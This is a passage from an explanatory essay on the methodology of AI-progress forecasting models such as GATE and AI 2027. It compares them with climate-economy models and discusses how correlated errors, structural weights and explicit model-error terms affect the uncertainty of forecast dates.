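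### Conditional projections and forecasts

A conditional projection describes what follows if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast also requires a view on whether they hold. Epoch AI offers GATE only as a conditional projection, and trusts the model's general patterns more than its numbers. One of GATE's assumptions is that AI improves only through more computation and better algorithms.

The general patterns depend on the equations too. In a review that Epoch AI published alongside GATE, Ryan Greenblatt objected that the model in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people. Such AI might, for example, change how quickly companies can build chip factories. He suspected that no parameter settings could make up for this. If he is right, widening the range of every parameter would still leave out the future he considers most likely.

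The AI Futures Project's modellers use their model to forecast. They argue that anyone forecasting AI progress has to weigh many considerations, and that a model makes this weighing explicit and shows which considerations matter most. Their best guess is that extrapolating quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone. Kokotajlo doesn't trust the model much, even for forecasting the automated coder, but he trusts no other single method more.

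Critics worry that so much detail makes the numbers look better supported than they are. Kwa accepts that complex models can be more accurate, but warns that they are more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true than specific ones like the scenario's, but says specific claims are worth working out even when each is unlikely.

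Economists have had this argument about climate change. Some of their models combine the climate and the economy to estimate the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that these models were close to useless for setting policy. The modeller chooses the discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today and has a huge effect on the estimate. The equation that converts warming into economic losses has almost no theory or data behind it at high temperatures. The models also provide very little information about the chance of a catastrophe, which Pindyck considered the most important question. He thought they created an illusion of precision, and later proposed asking experts directly about extreme outcomes.

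Economists including John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended the models. They accepted that parts were weak, but argued that governments still have to put some value on emissions, and that an explicit model is easier to inspect and improve than an expert's unstated reasoning.

Pindyck's criticism fits the time-horizon threshold closely, because the threshold, like the damage equation, applies far outside the data and strongly affects the result. His charge of false precision is less fair to forecasters who publish their adjustments and give a range running to 2085. His alternative of asking experts also looks weaker for AI. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. In the later survey, the median for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years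 after the median for the other milestone, even though the two sound similar. Without a model, experts' forecasts can evidently depend as much on how a question is framed as a model's forecasts depend on its equations.

### Several models, weights and a term for error

Comparing several models helps most when their errors are independent. If k models each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have a correlation of c, the variance of their average is

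σ² × (c + (1−c)/k)

Averaging four models halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 12% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure). The models of AI progress have a lot in common. Cotra's compute requirement reappears in the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, and Kwa took his parameter ranges partly from other timelines models. Their agreement on the early 2030s is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent models would be.

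Sarma and colleagues recommend involving people from other fields, such as econometrics and the history of technology, and paying independent institutions to test influential models. An outside test would have been useful for *AI 2027*, in which titotal and Peter Johnson found errors that the modellers had missed. But outside tests can't replace data, and METR explains in its note on the simpler model that a backtest on the years before 2026 is probably not feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

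Another remedy is to give each structure a weight. If one set of equations gives 2029 and another 2034, equal weights add a standard deviation of 2.5 years to the uncertainty within each. The August forecasts do this only for the method that sets the compute requirement. The rest of the model is the same in every case, so an error there affects all three dates. Weights also cover only structures that someone has thought of. In April 2025, the modellers couldn't have given a weight to stronger diminishing returns, because they didn't know their equations left them out.

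An explicit term for model error can allow for such surprises, and Halstead's adjustment can be rewritten as one. Cutting 70% to 60% and 90% to 80% is equivalent to giving the model 75% weight and the other 25% to a view in which the automated coder has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. Other combinations would give the same totals, but writing one down shows readers how much he distrusts the model and what he expects if it is wrong.

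A modeller can also multiply each simulated waiting time by a random error factor. In the worked example with the inputs to *AI 2027*, an error factor with an 80% range from about half to double widens the forecast range from 30–124 months to roughly 23–157 months. Even this may be too narrow, because changes to the equations and code in the *AI 2027* revision added about three years to an original wait of 21 months, multiplying it by 2.7. An error term wide enough to make such a change unremarkable, with σ equal to 1, would give a range of 14 months to almost 22 years.

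The direction of the error is also uncertain. In December, Lifland assumed that correcting for unknown mistakes would mostly move the automated coder's arrival later, based largely on his experience with one model. By April his median was slightly earlier than the model output he had adjusted, and by November he expected an even more demanding milestone in 2027. If that forecast is right, his December adjustment moved the date in the wrong direction. He published the model's output and his adjusted forecast separately, so readers can at least score both.
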